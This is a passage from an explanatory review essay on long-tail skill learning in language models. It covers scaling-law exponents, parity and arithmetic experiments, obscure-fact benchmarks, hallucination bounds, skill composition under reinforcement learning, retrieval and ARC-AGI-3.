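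Average learning time fell as token frequency rose, with only small fluctuations. So in real text, the tokens a model still hasn't learned late in training are disproportionately rare, which fits the pessimistic view.

But a token's frequency can differ from how often the skill needed to predict it is used. A rare surname is easy to predict if it appeared in the previous sentence, because copying is a very common skill. Models also learned tokens later if predicting them required a long stretch of context, and they learned code later than books or ordinary web pages. Wang and colleagues looked at each factor separately, so it is unclear how much of the frequency effect would remain after accounting for the others.

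Artificial tasks can isolate the effect of frequency. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 unrelated parity tasks of equal complexity that differed only in how often they appeared. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the tasks in exact order from most to least frequent. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that this happens because parameters useful for frequent skills change much faster, so a network largely finishes learning one skill before starting the next, and the skills hardly interact.

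### Rare skills can take less training than predicted

Skills can be learned in order of frequency even when frequency alone wrongly predicts how long each one takes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

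They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters. The simplest optimizer changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. A skill ten times rarer has a tenth of the effect, so it takes about ten times as long to learn. Another optimizer, SignGD, moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the errors only to choose the direction. While the network still has a lot of error on the common skill, that error determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned the common skill, its error on the rare skill determines the directions, and the steps are still full-sized.

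In a simplified simulation with SignGD, as the gap in frequency between two skills grew, the time needed to learn the rarer one levelled off at about twice the time needed for the common one. The result for Adam, a very widely used optimizer, fell between the two. This may explain why, in the experiment with 500 parity subtasks, a subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as many steps to learn.

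If the network learns skills one after another and each takes the same number of steps, the number of steps needed to reach skill n is proportional to n. The exponent for training steps is then α, the same as for parameters, instead of the smaller α/(α+1). Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with several settings of Adam, and the best settings usually gave exponents between these two predictions.

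This makes the forecast for rare skills more hopeful, but only up to a point. By the time the network reaches skill n, it has seen a number of examples of that skill proportional to n × n^(−(α+1)), or n^(−α). If α is 0.35, it would have to learn the millionth skill from less than 1% as many examples as the first. At some rank there will be too few examples to identify the skill at all, even with a better optimizer that stops common skills from crowding out rare ones.

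The optimizer can also keep skills from being learned in order of frequency. In a simulation where 40 skills competed for ten dimensions, a model trained with an optimizer called Lion learned some skills completely and others not at all. Which ones it learned was partly random, and it missed some frequent skills while learning rarer ones. If large models behave like this, they will lack some fairly common skills.

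### Equally common skills of different difficulty

Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, each equally common. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. If frequency alone decided the order, it should have learned all ten lengths at about the same time.

They then trained a second model on a mix in which the shortest expressions were about 100 times as common as the longest. Of 10,000 test expressions, 5,955 had measurable learning times in both runs, and the orders in which the two models learned them had a correlation of 0.87. This is weaker evidence that frequency alone doesn't decide the order than it may seem, because the second mix made the easy expressions more common, so difficulty and frequency favoured the same order. Making the long expressions more common would have been a harder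 test.

In an experiment more directly relevant to rare skills, they paused training at three points and moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from expressions the model had learned early to expressions it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Expressions far ahead of the model's current stage helped little over the next 10,000 steps. In a separate run, the researchers gave random wrong answers to expressions that the reference model had never learned. This hardly affected progress, so the model had evidently been learning almost nothing from the correct answers.

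The claim that a developer can fix a named gap with a thousand well-chosen examples holds only if the model trains on them when it is able to learn from them. An example that teaches it nothing at one stage of training may be very useful later.

Picking the right examples automatically is also hard. When Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 10,000 steps, they gave more weight to tokens with a high loss. This helped most when they stopped the weighting after the first 2,000 steps, and continuing it could slow training down. They suspect that the weighting also amplified noise, since some tokens have a high loss only because they are impossible to predict.

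### Skills that need other skills

Frequency alone most clearly fails to explain what is learned first when one skill depends on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity task so that its subtasks could be combined. In each of four simple subtasks, the network determined whether the sum of four particular bits was odd or even. In a composite subtask, it did the same for all 16 of those bits together. The input contained 64 bits, and the network had to discover which ones mattered.

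When the training data contained the simple and composite subtasks in equal shares, composite examples made up a fifth of the data, and 27 of 40 networks learned the composite. When the data contained only composite examples, none of the 40 did, even after 2 billion examples. The networks therefore learned the composite only when it was less frequent.

This is probably because the simple subtasks split an enormous search into smaller ones. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already computes the four smaller parities only has to combine them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite faster and somewhat more reliably than networks with one. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that many specialized systems do well when trained only on data from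 their own field.

Liu and colleagues used a smaller version to test whether the composite came late simply because it was harder, regardless of what the network already knew. A network learned two parities of two bits each and a third parity of all four bits. It made rapid progress on the third task right after finishing the other two. When they replaced the third task with an equally common parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it. Evidently, the network had reused what it learned from the first two tasks to learn the original third one.

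Minniti and colleagues put frequency and prerequisites into one formula. The time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to

κ / p

where p is the skill's use frequency and κ is its *conditional complexity*, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. The quantization model is the case where κ is the same for every skill. Learning a component lowers κ for everything built from it, so a rare skill with familiar components can arrive well before its frequency alone would suggest.

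But frequency can override this order. In another of their tasks, each "child" computation built on the output of a "parent". The network learned the parents first when children appeared only 1.1 times as often as parents, but when children appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the parents. If language models do the same, they could answer common composite questions well without having the reusable parts that rare combinations require. That would weaken the case for the optimistic view, although nobody has shown it in a large model.

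For language models, the best evidence on learning order comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which tests the "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that models learn skills in a stable order that reflects how the skills combine. The paper uses 91 small tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and a composite version also requires capital letters. The researchers recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task during its first trillion tokens of training.

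Models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned skills in similar orders. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The paper's text refers to nine models in four families, but its comparison covers all 45 pairs of ten models. Rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Two models trained on very different data mixes, one weighted towards code and the other towards ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87.

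The agreement across training mixes suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation, but the researchers did not measure how often each skill was useful in each mix. Even very different collections of text might require copying more often than arithmetic. The orders also agreed much less when the researchers instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

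Models usually learned prerequisites first. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned the composite no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three they learned it before both. A model can use a skill inside a larger task before it passes a separate test of that skill, so the parts researchers name may not be the parts the model uses.

If prerequisites matter this much, the forecast for a rare skill depends on its components. A rare skill built from common parts should be relatively easy to learn, but one whose parts are also rare may need a sequence of examples, and more examples of the final task might not help.

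Supplying the missing structure sometimes works better than waiting for rare examples. Minniti and colleagues trained networks to write numerals as English words, and the networks made many errors on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. An ordinary network got 61.7% of such numbers right. When training also guided the network's internal steps towards those of a hand-written procedure, it got 89.0% right. This remedy is limited to skills that people can spell out as a procedure.

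### Sudden and gradual learning

The quantization model also assumes that a network has either learned a skill or not, which fits poorly with the gradual improvement on most tokens in the Pythia models. Some of the sharp drops varied with the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting parameters, so a sharp drop in a single series of models may be due to chance.

Defenders of the model explain gradual curves by distinguishing two kinds of token. A *single-skill* token, which might be the next number in a sequence, depends on one skill, so its loss falls in one step when the network learns that skill. A *many-skill* token depends on several skills, so its loss falls in several smaller steps. For example, predicting the last word of a detective story may take grammar, a sense of the style and an idea of who committed the crime. If there are enough steps, the curve looks smooth.

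Minniti and colleagues showed that this can happen when the skills are known. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with one that all the tasks shared. The private parity alone determined the answer for half the inputs, while the answer for the other half also depended on the shared parity. On the task they highlight, the loss first fell to about half a bit, which is the loss expected from a network that knows only the private parity. It stayed there until the network learned the shared parity, then fell to nearly zero.

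The token curves of Wang and colleagues seem to support sudden learning more than the Pythia curves did. In their examples from three independent runs, the same token's loss dropped at a similar time and in a similar way, which is evidence that the drops weren't due to luck. They fit an S-shaped curve to the losses, but such a curve can be steep or shallow, so a good fit doesn't show that a drop was abrupt. They say they use the curve only as a convenient description.

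A model's performance on rare inputs depends largely on how much it gains from having only some of the skills they require. If partial knowledge helps, as it did in the parity tasks, performance should decline gradually as inputs become more unusual. If an input requires all of its skills at once, the model will fail until it has learned the one that takes longest to learn. The same system could benefit from partial knowledge when predicting words but need every skill to carry out a long task.

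### Separate clusters or one connected whole

Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes how skills could be separate even though a network learns each one gradually. Brill uses percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join into clusters.

We can picture all possible inputs as points on a grid, with similar inputs next to each other. Two neighbours are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. A learner can generalize from one linked point to another, but it can only memorize a point that has no links. Let p be the fraction of neighbouring pairs that are linked.

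When p is below a threshold, the links form many separate clusters. Each cluster works like a skill in the quantization model, and learning one doesn't help with the others. As p rises past the threshold, one cluster suddenly spans the whole grid. Well above the threshold, nearly everything belongs to that cluster, and performance on rare inputs improves along with performance on common ones as the network grows.

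At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law. If the data vary in at least six dimensions, the kth largest cluster's size is proportional to 1/k². This corresponds to a Zipf exponent of 2, or α = 1 in the quantization model. So even if skills are separate, the tail could be short enough to matter little on average.

Learning within a cluster is gradual. The network's error on a cluster falls as a power of the capacity it gives that cluster, and an efficient network gives larger clusters more capacity. Smooth loss curves for individual tokens are evidence against skills that a network either has or lacks, but on this account they are not evidence against separate skills.

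Brill argues informally that real datasets lie near the threshold because people tend to collect data that are both useful and learnable. Data far below the threshold resemble random noise, and memorizing them is useless. Far above it, the right answer depends on so many features at once that learning is very inefficient. But no mechanism forces p towards the threshold, and nobody has measured p for ordinary text. Brill tested the mathematics on simulated clusters with a simple predictor that relied on the nearest known points, so it remains open whether neural networks trained on real data behave this way.

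### What the refitted exponents imply

These accounts predict different relations between the scaling exponents for parameters and for data. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula is often called the Chinchilla law, had reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The data exponent was close to the quantization model's prediction of about 0.25 (0.34/1.34).

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same results and, as Brill reports, got exponents of 0.35 ± 0.02 for parameters and 0.37 ± 0.02 for data. The quantization model requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, at about 0.26 if the parameter exponent is 0.35. The measured data exponent is higher than this by nearly five times the combined uncertainty, if the errors in the two exponents are independent.

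| Account | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted Chinchilla law | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 6.5 times as much |
| Quantization model, α = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | about 14 times as much |
| Skills learned strictly one after another, α = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | about 7 times as much |
| Clusters at the percolation threshold | 1 or 0.39 | 0.5 | 4 times as much |

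Liu and colleagues point out that strictly sequential learning comes closest, but they don't claim that it fully describes how language models scale. It is a theory of training steps, so the comparison assumes that more steps mean more fresh data. The percolation account has two parameter exponents because it counts a network's effective degrees of freedom, and nobody knows how to convert these into parameters. Brill takes the higher data exponent as a sign that more efficient learning may still be possible.

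The mismatch doesn't rule out separate skills. The quantization model assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Minniti and colleagues drop that assumption. If the number of parameters the kth skill takes up grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes α/(1+δ), while the data exponent can stay at α/(α+1). Setting α to 0.59 and δ to 0.68 reproduces both refitted exponents. A skill ten times further down the list would then take up about five times as many parameters. But with a second adjustable constant, the theory can match many pairs of exponents, so the agreement is weak evidence for it.

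The refit still makes the long-tail forecast less pessimistic. If avoidable loss tracks the unlearned mass, halving the tail would take less than half as much data as the quantization model implied. That assumption may be wrong, because in the Random Hierarchy Model nothing about the tail could be inferred from the exponent of next-token loss.

### Common mechanisms that are hard to learn

In January 2026, Michaud defended a "weak quanta hypothesis", which is more modest than the original theory. He allowed for mechanisms that are common but hard to learn, which the original ordering by frequency doesn't account for. He also said that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis.

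The long-tail model is hard to refute, as the evidence on order and discreteness shows. If the loss curve for a token is smooth, a defender can say that the token needs many skills. If a network learns a rare skill early, it may already have had the components, and if it learns a common skill late, that skill may be hard. Without an independent way to list the skills and measure their difficulty, a defender can explain almost any result. More specific versions of the model can be refuted, however. The version in which all skills are the same size and learning time is inversely proportional to frequency conflicts with the refitted exponents and with the timing of the parity tasks.

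Mechanisms that are needed often but are hard to learn could change the forecast considerably. Suppose one input in a hundred requires a mechanism that is a million times harder to learn than a typical skill. By the formula κ/p, a network would learn it at about the same time as an ordinary skill needed once in 100 million inputs. Until then, the network would fail on 1% of inputs, many of which might look ordinary.

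More examples of the same kind would fix such a failure only slowly. In an extreme case, networks never learned 16-bit parity even when it made up all their data. Adding simpler examples that teach the prerequisites helped, and so did adding a layer. For some mechanisms, writing out the intermediate steps may also help. If developers find what is missing, a model could improve quickly on a whole class of inputs that depend on the same mechanism, including rare ones. A scaling law fitted beforehand would not predict that improvement, because its loss floor includes the loss from skipped skills.

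## Rare facts and rare procedures compared

A model can learn the year a small town's bridge opened only from text that states it, because the year can't be worked out from other facts. But a model can add two numbers that nobody has added before if it has learned addition from other sums. If larger models handle rare cases through structure those cases share with common ones, rarity should lower their accuracy much less on procedures than on arbitrary facts. If every rare item needs its own examples, rarity should lower accuracy on both about equally.

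### Facts and the documents that state them

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate how often the model had read the answer, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

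People who could consult the relevant text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves were probably why models did better on such questions.

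When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer depended on how often either appeared alone. For example, training on thousands of pages about Florence doesn't help a model name the minor poets born there if almost none of those pages mention them.

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that matching people, or a strong specialized system, would take more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times BLOOM's size. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower, which shows how uncertain such extrapolations are. Kandpal and colleagues didn't expect more text to help much either, because five large, separately gathered collections of text covered much the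 same facts.

### Size, age and obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested much larger models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a museum, university or sports club was founded, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Li sorted the questions with a ladder of six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier if the third model on the ladder answered it and the second did not. The seventh tier contains the questions that no model on the ladder answered. After outside critics found problems with the first version, Li simplified the scoring and removed 89 faulty questions, which left 1,311.

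Li then compared 93 models whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

A model's age made almost no difference to its accuracy on obscure facts. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Li compares this with the "Densing Law", the observation that the model size needed for a given level of ability has been halving about every three and a half months. If accuracy on obscure facts had followed that trend, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

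The same analysis of scores that developers had published gave very different results for different tests:

| Test | Mostly measures | Models | R² with size | Monthly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
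| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

For models of a fixed size, scores thus rose about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about one point a year on Li's questions. We would expect this difference if better training methods improve procedures, which many problems share, but cannot compress arbitrary facts. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from developers training for well-known tests, a possibility Li also raises.

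Li's correlation with model size is probably somewhat inflated, because Li discarded questions that a smaller model on the ladder got right and a larger one missed. These were about 15% of the candidates, and removing them favours questions on which size matters. SimpleQA was not filtered this way and shows nearly the same pattern, though for only ten models.

The finding about age may understate what newer models have learned if they decline to answer more often, because Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it also declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier model. At the upper end of Li's interval, a year of progress would be worth nearly as much as doubling a model's size, which would still be slow by the standards of the field.

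### The space a fact takes up

Li explains the result by a limit on how much a model can store. Experiments with artificial facts suggest that a language model can store about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Another estimate is 3.6 bits. A model that stores b bits per parameter needs at least F/b parameters to store F bits of facts.

Suppose an institution could have been founded in any of 500 years. Identifying the right year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years. The real number would be lower, because the model also has to store which institution each year belongs to, along with grammar, arithmetic and everything else it can do. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit but can't reduce the 9 bits, unless founding years follow a pattern that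 narrows the choice.

Which facts a model learns depends on how many times it reads them as well as on the limit. A trillion parameters have room for far more facts than Li's questions cover. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Li's results also show that each fact has to be common enough itself, even when its subject is famous. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names and 47% of questions about founding years. For the most obscure things, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, but few of those texts mention the year it opened. Models did better on journals' founding years than the journals' fame would suggest,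 and they did worse on those of towns, probably because a town's founding date tends to appear only in a history section.

Reasoning before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model hasn't stored, such as the year a bridge opened.

### How the forecast has fared

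The straight-line trend that Kandpal and colleagues found has held up well, but their forecast of 10^18 parameters now looks far too pessimistic. On Li's third tier, models with under a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest open models scored up to 97%. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth tier. Its size is secret, but Li's rough estimate, allowing for all of its variants, is 1.5 to 17 trillion parameters. Even the top of that range is tens of thousands of times below the forecast.

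Li's account suggests a reason. For equally obscure facts, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of model size increases, rising slowly at first and then faster. A line fitted to the slow part would greatly overestimate the model size needed for high accuracy. Li's results don't directly test the forecast, because Li used different questions and couldn't observe how often the training text stated each answer. Li also sorted the questions into tiers by which models answered them, which makes each tier's curve look steeper.

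Models still fail on rare facts, but the facts they miss are now rarer. The best models correctly answered only about 22% to 28% of the questions in the seventh tier, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If each tenfold increase in model size keeps adding a similar number of points, the results will roughly match the quantization model's prediction that a large enough model can learn any given fact, but no model can learn them all.

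Models can also begin to recall individual facts quite suddenly. For three years, Li asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest. Michaud similarly tested models with a question about his own paper, which they failed until late 2025. Neither case shows whether the models improved because they were larger or because more text about the subject had appeared.

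### Guessing at facts seen once

GPT-4o's invented challenge names are an example of *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, connects the rate of hallucination to the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Roughly, for facts that follow no pattern,

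hallucination rate ≥ share of training statements whose fact appears only once

with deductions for sampling error, for the small chance that a guess is right, and for poor *calibration*, meaning a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to statements and how often such statements really occur.

The argument uses a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, and an example with birthdays shows how it works.

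1. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text.
2. By the Good–Turing estimate, if one drew another statement from the same source, there would be about a 20% chance that it gave a birthday missing from the text.
3. A well-calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will concern birthdays it has never read.
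4. It can only guess at these, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. So about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

The training text in this example contains no errors. With a million statements, the allowance for sampling error is only about half a percentage point.

The 20% in step 2 is the same quantity as the error of Hutter's memorizing learner, so if the facts have a long tail, it also falls slowly as the text grows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that in such data, a constant fraction of distinct items often appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection is.

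The bound doesn't apply to statements that follow from a rule. A model can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 even if it never saw the two numbers together in training. Many interesting statements fall between such comparisons and facts like a person's birthday, because existing knowledge makes them plausible but doesn't establish whether they are true.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the theory to this middle ground. They assume that each candidate discovery's probability of being true lies between α and β (unrelated to the scaling exponents). If that probability is always one in ten, a model that proposes such candidates will produce nine falsehoods for every discovery. They also show that the share of facts seen once limits how much a well-calibrated model can discover, since discoveries, like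 hallucinations, are statements the model hasn't read.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. The targets had become known only after the models' original training. Models whose training sets contained more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries, and the variety of the training sets didn't explain the difference. A long tail in the training data can therefore help a model with new cases when those cases share structure with old ones.

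When a model doesn't know a pure fact, such as a birthday, it should decline to answer rather than guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Li's revised scoring has the same property, although Li uses it to measure knowledge rather than to train models.

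Developers can get a model to decline more often when it doesn't know the answer, without teaching it any new facts. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer one of Li's obscure questions correctly, it gave a false answer 98% to 99% of the time and otherwise declined. For the small versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3% to 4%. When a model declines, the user still doesn't get the fact but knows to look elsewhere.

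### Procedures and their rare variants

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined which training documents had affected the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a given document had a different weight in training.

For factual questions, each answer depended on a largely separate set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated the method, for example with a formula or code, but they usually didn't contain the answer. This is direct evidence of shared structure, at least for problems that use a common method. It is weaker evidence about rare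 methods.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested rare methods in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, while most other shifts are rare. Someone who can undo a shift of 13 should also be able to undo a shift of 2, but GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 13. It was also much better at the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit than at an equally simple formula with no practical use.

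The probability of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher's rules are the same in both cases, so a model that was following them would have done equally well on both.

A year later, the same group repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better on rare variants, mostly closing the gap with common ones, though the gap reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

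So frequency did limit how well GPT-4 carried out procedures, even when a common variant contained everything the rare one needed. o1 probably improved by working through the steps, since counting two letters along the alphabet is a common skill even if the cipher that uses it is rare. If so, earlier models already had many of the skills needed but often failed to use them.

A model has to learn a rare word's meaning, an arbitrary fact, from examples. But once it has worked out that the word is a verb, general rules of grammar determine much of how the word is used. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests both meaning and grammar with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, built around words that were rare in the training text. The models, trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, did poorly on rare words, and differences between model designs were much larger there than on common words.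 So the number of examples a model needs (the threshold τ in the quantization model) seems to depend on its design.

### Training models to combine skills

The theory of composition doesn't settle whether a model that has the component skills will combine them in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers.

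The smallest model afterwards solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of those with six, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. In another experiment, the researchers removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all the four-number forms built from it. The model still learned to produce these solutions. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for puzzles that required them.

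The experiment also separates difficulty from frequency. An ordinary puzzle generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways and A/(B − C/D) in only one, so the second would be very rare. Park and colleagues made all patterns about equally common, and accuracy still differed widely between them. When the smallest model's solution divided one expression by another, it was correct 88% of the time if each side contained two numbers, 77% if three of the numbers came before the division sign, and 61% if three came after it. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

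Park and colleagues think the last kind is hard because the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out the complicated part. They found a related pattern in a model that writes formal proofs. Proofs with the larger subtask second made up 35% of the examples it first learned from, but only 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own attempts, and a kind of solution that seldom succeeds is seldom rewarded. Training could therefore make a difficult procedure even rarer. But the evidence for that is weak, because the researchers had no copy of the model from just before the reinforcement learning.

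In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether practising the parts of a task separately is enough. Their tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while another practised sequences of operations in which each step started from the result of the last.

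Models that practised single operations got better at those operations but only a little better at sequences, especially sequences that alternated between inserting and deleting, while models that practised sequences improved at both. The difference was greatest in tasks with several branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. On these tasks, models that had practised only the parts did each part almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer.

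He and colleagues give a bound that explains how this can happen:

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error on single operations, and C measures how poorly the practice examples cover the situations that arise midway through a long task. Suppose every long task passes once through a certain kind of intermediate state, but only one practice example in a thousand contains it. If the model always fails on that state and never on anything else, ε is 0.1% and C is at least 1,000. The model is 99.9% accurate on single operations but fails every long task. A situation that is rare in training can therefore occur in every long task, even when each operation is familiar.

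These results are consistent with those of Park and colleagues, whose models were trained on whole puzzles from the start. Both studies suggest that models can apply what they have learned to new structures if training includes examples that combine skills.

Transfer was weaker when a task needed a skill that training had not included. He and colleagues took models that had practised on sequences and tested them on data with several dimensions, and on problems that required them to first translate a story about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies into a formal task. Performance improved only modestly. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are better evidence of how the kinds of transfer compare than of what the largest models can do.

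### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if it can find it. In *retrieval*, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with the GPT-Neo models. When they supplied a paragraph known to contain the answer, accuracy rose greatly, and the models did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones, as people had. When they instead supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by an ordinary keyword search, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts.

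This is a strong reply to the forecast of 10^18 parameters because the model no longer has to store every fact. It only needs the skill of using a document, which it can practise on common facts. The search program still found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts, and it cannot find a fact that nobody has written down.

Sources can also be less reliable on rare facts. Li checked small samples of obscure Wikidata entries against the web and found that about 95% of founding years were right, but only 25% of organizations' headquarters were. The incorrect headquarters were often out of date. Li also had to rewrite questions such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", because several places have that name. A model that retrieves a document about the wrong Putnam may give a false answer and cite a real source for it.

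Retrieval helps less when a model has trouble using information. Badhe and colleagues describe a medical study, MIMIC-RD, in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs. A search could find a description of the right disease, but only if the model searched for the right combination of signs. The model would still have to judge whether a rare disease explained those signs better than a common one.

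## How the newest systems do on unfamiliar tasks and repeated trials

If a model needs separate examples of every kind of situation, it should do badly on tasks that nobody had set before its training ended. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games built to be new in this sense. The best AI models at the time scored under 1%, but a newer model scored 99.9% in September.

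### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), explains that the designers avoided similarities with existing games. They also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from text would not help. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, some things fall and some things pursue goals.

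The designers also tried to make the games differ from one another. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical test for structure shared between the games, but it can't show how closely they resemble the tasks that AI developers use for training.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private and harder, and their mechanics overlap little with the public games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they encountered it.

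A model's score on a level, up to a cap, is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that finishes every level with three times as many actions as the baseline scores only about 11%. The scores therefore make progress look more abrupt than a count of finished levels would.

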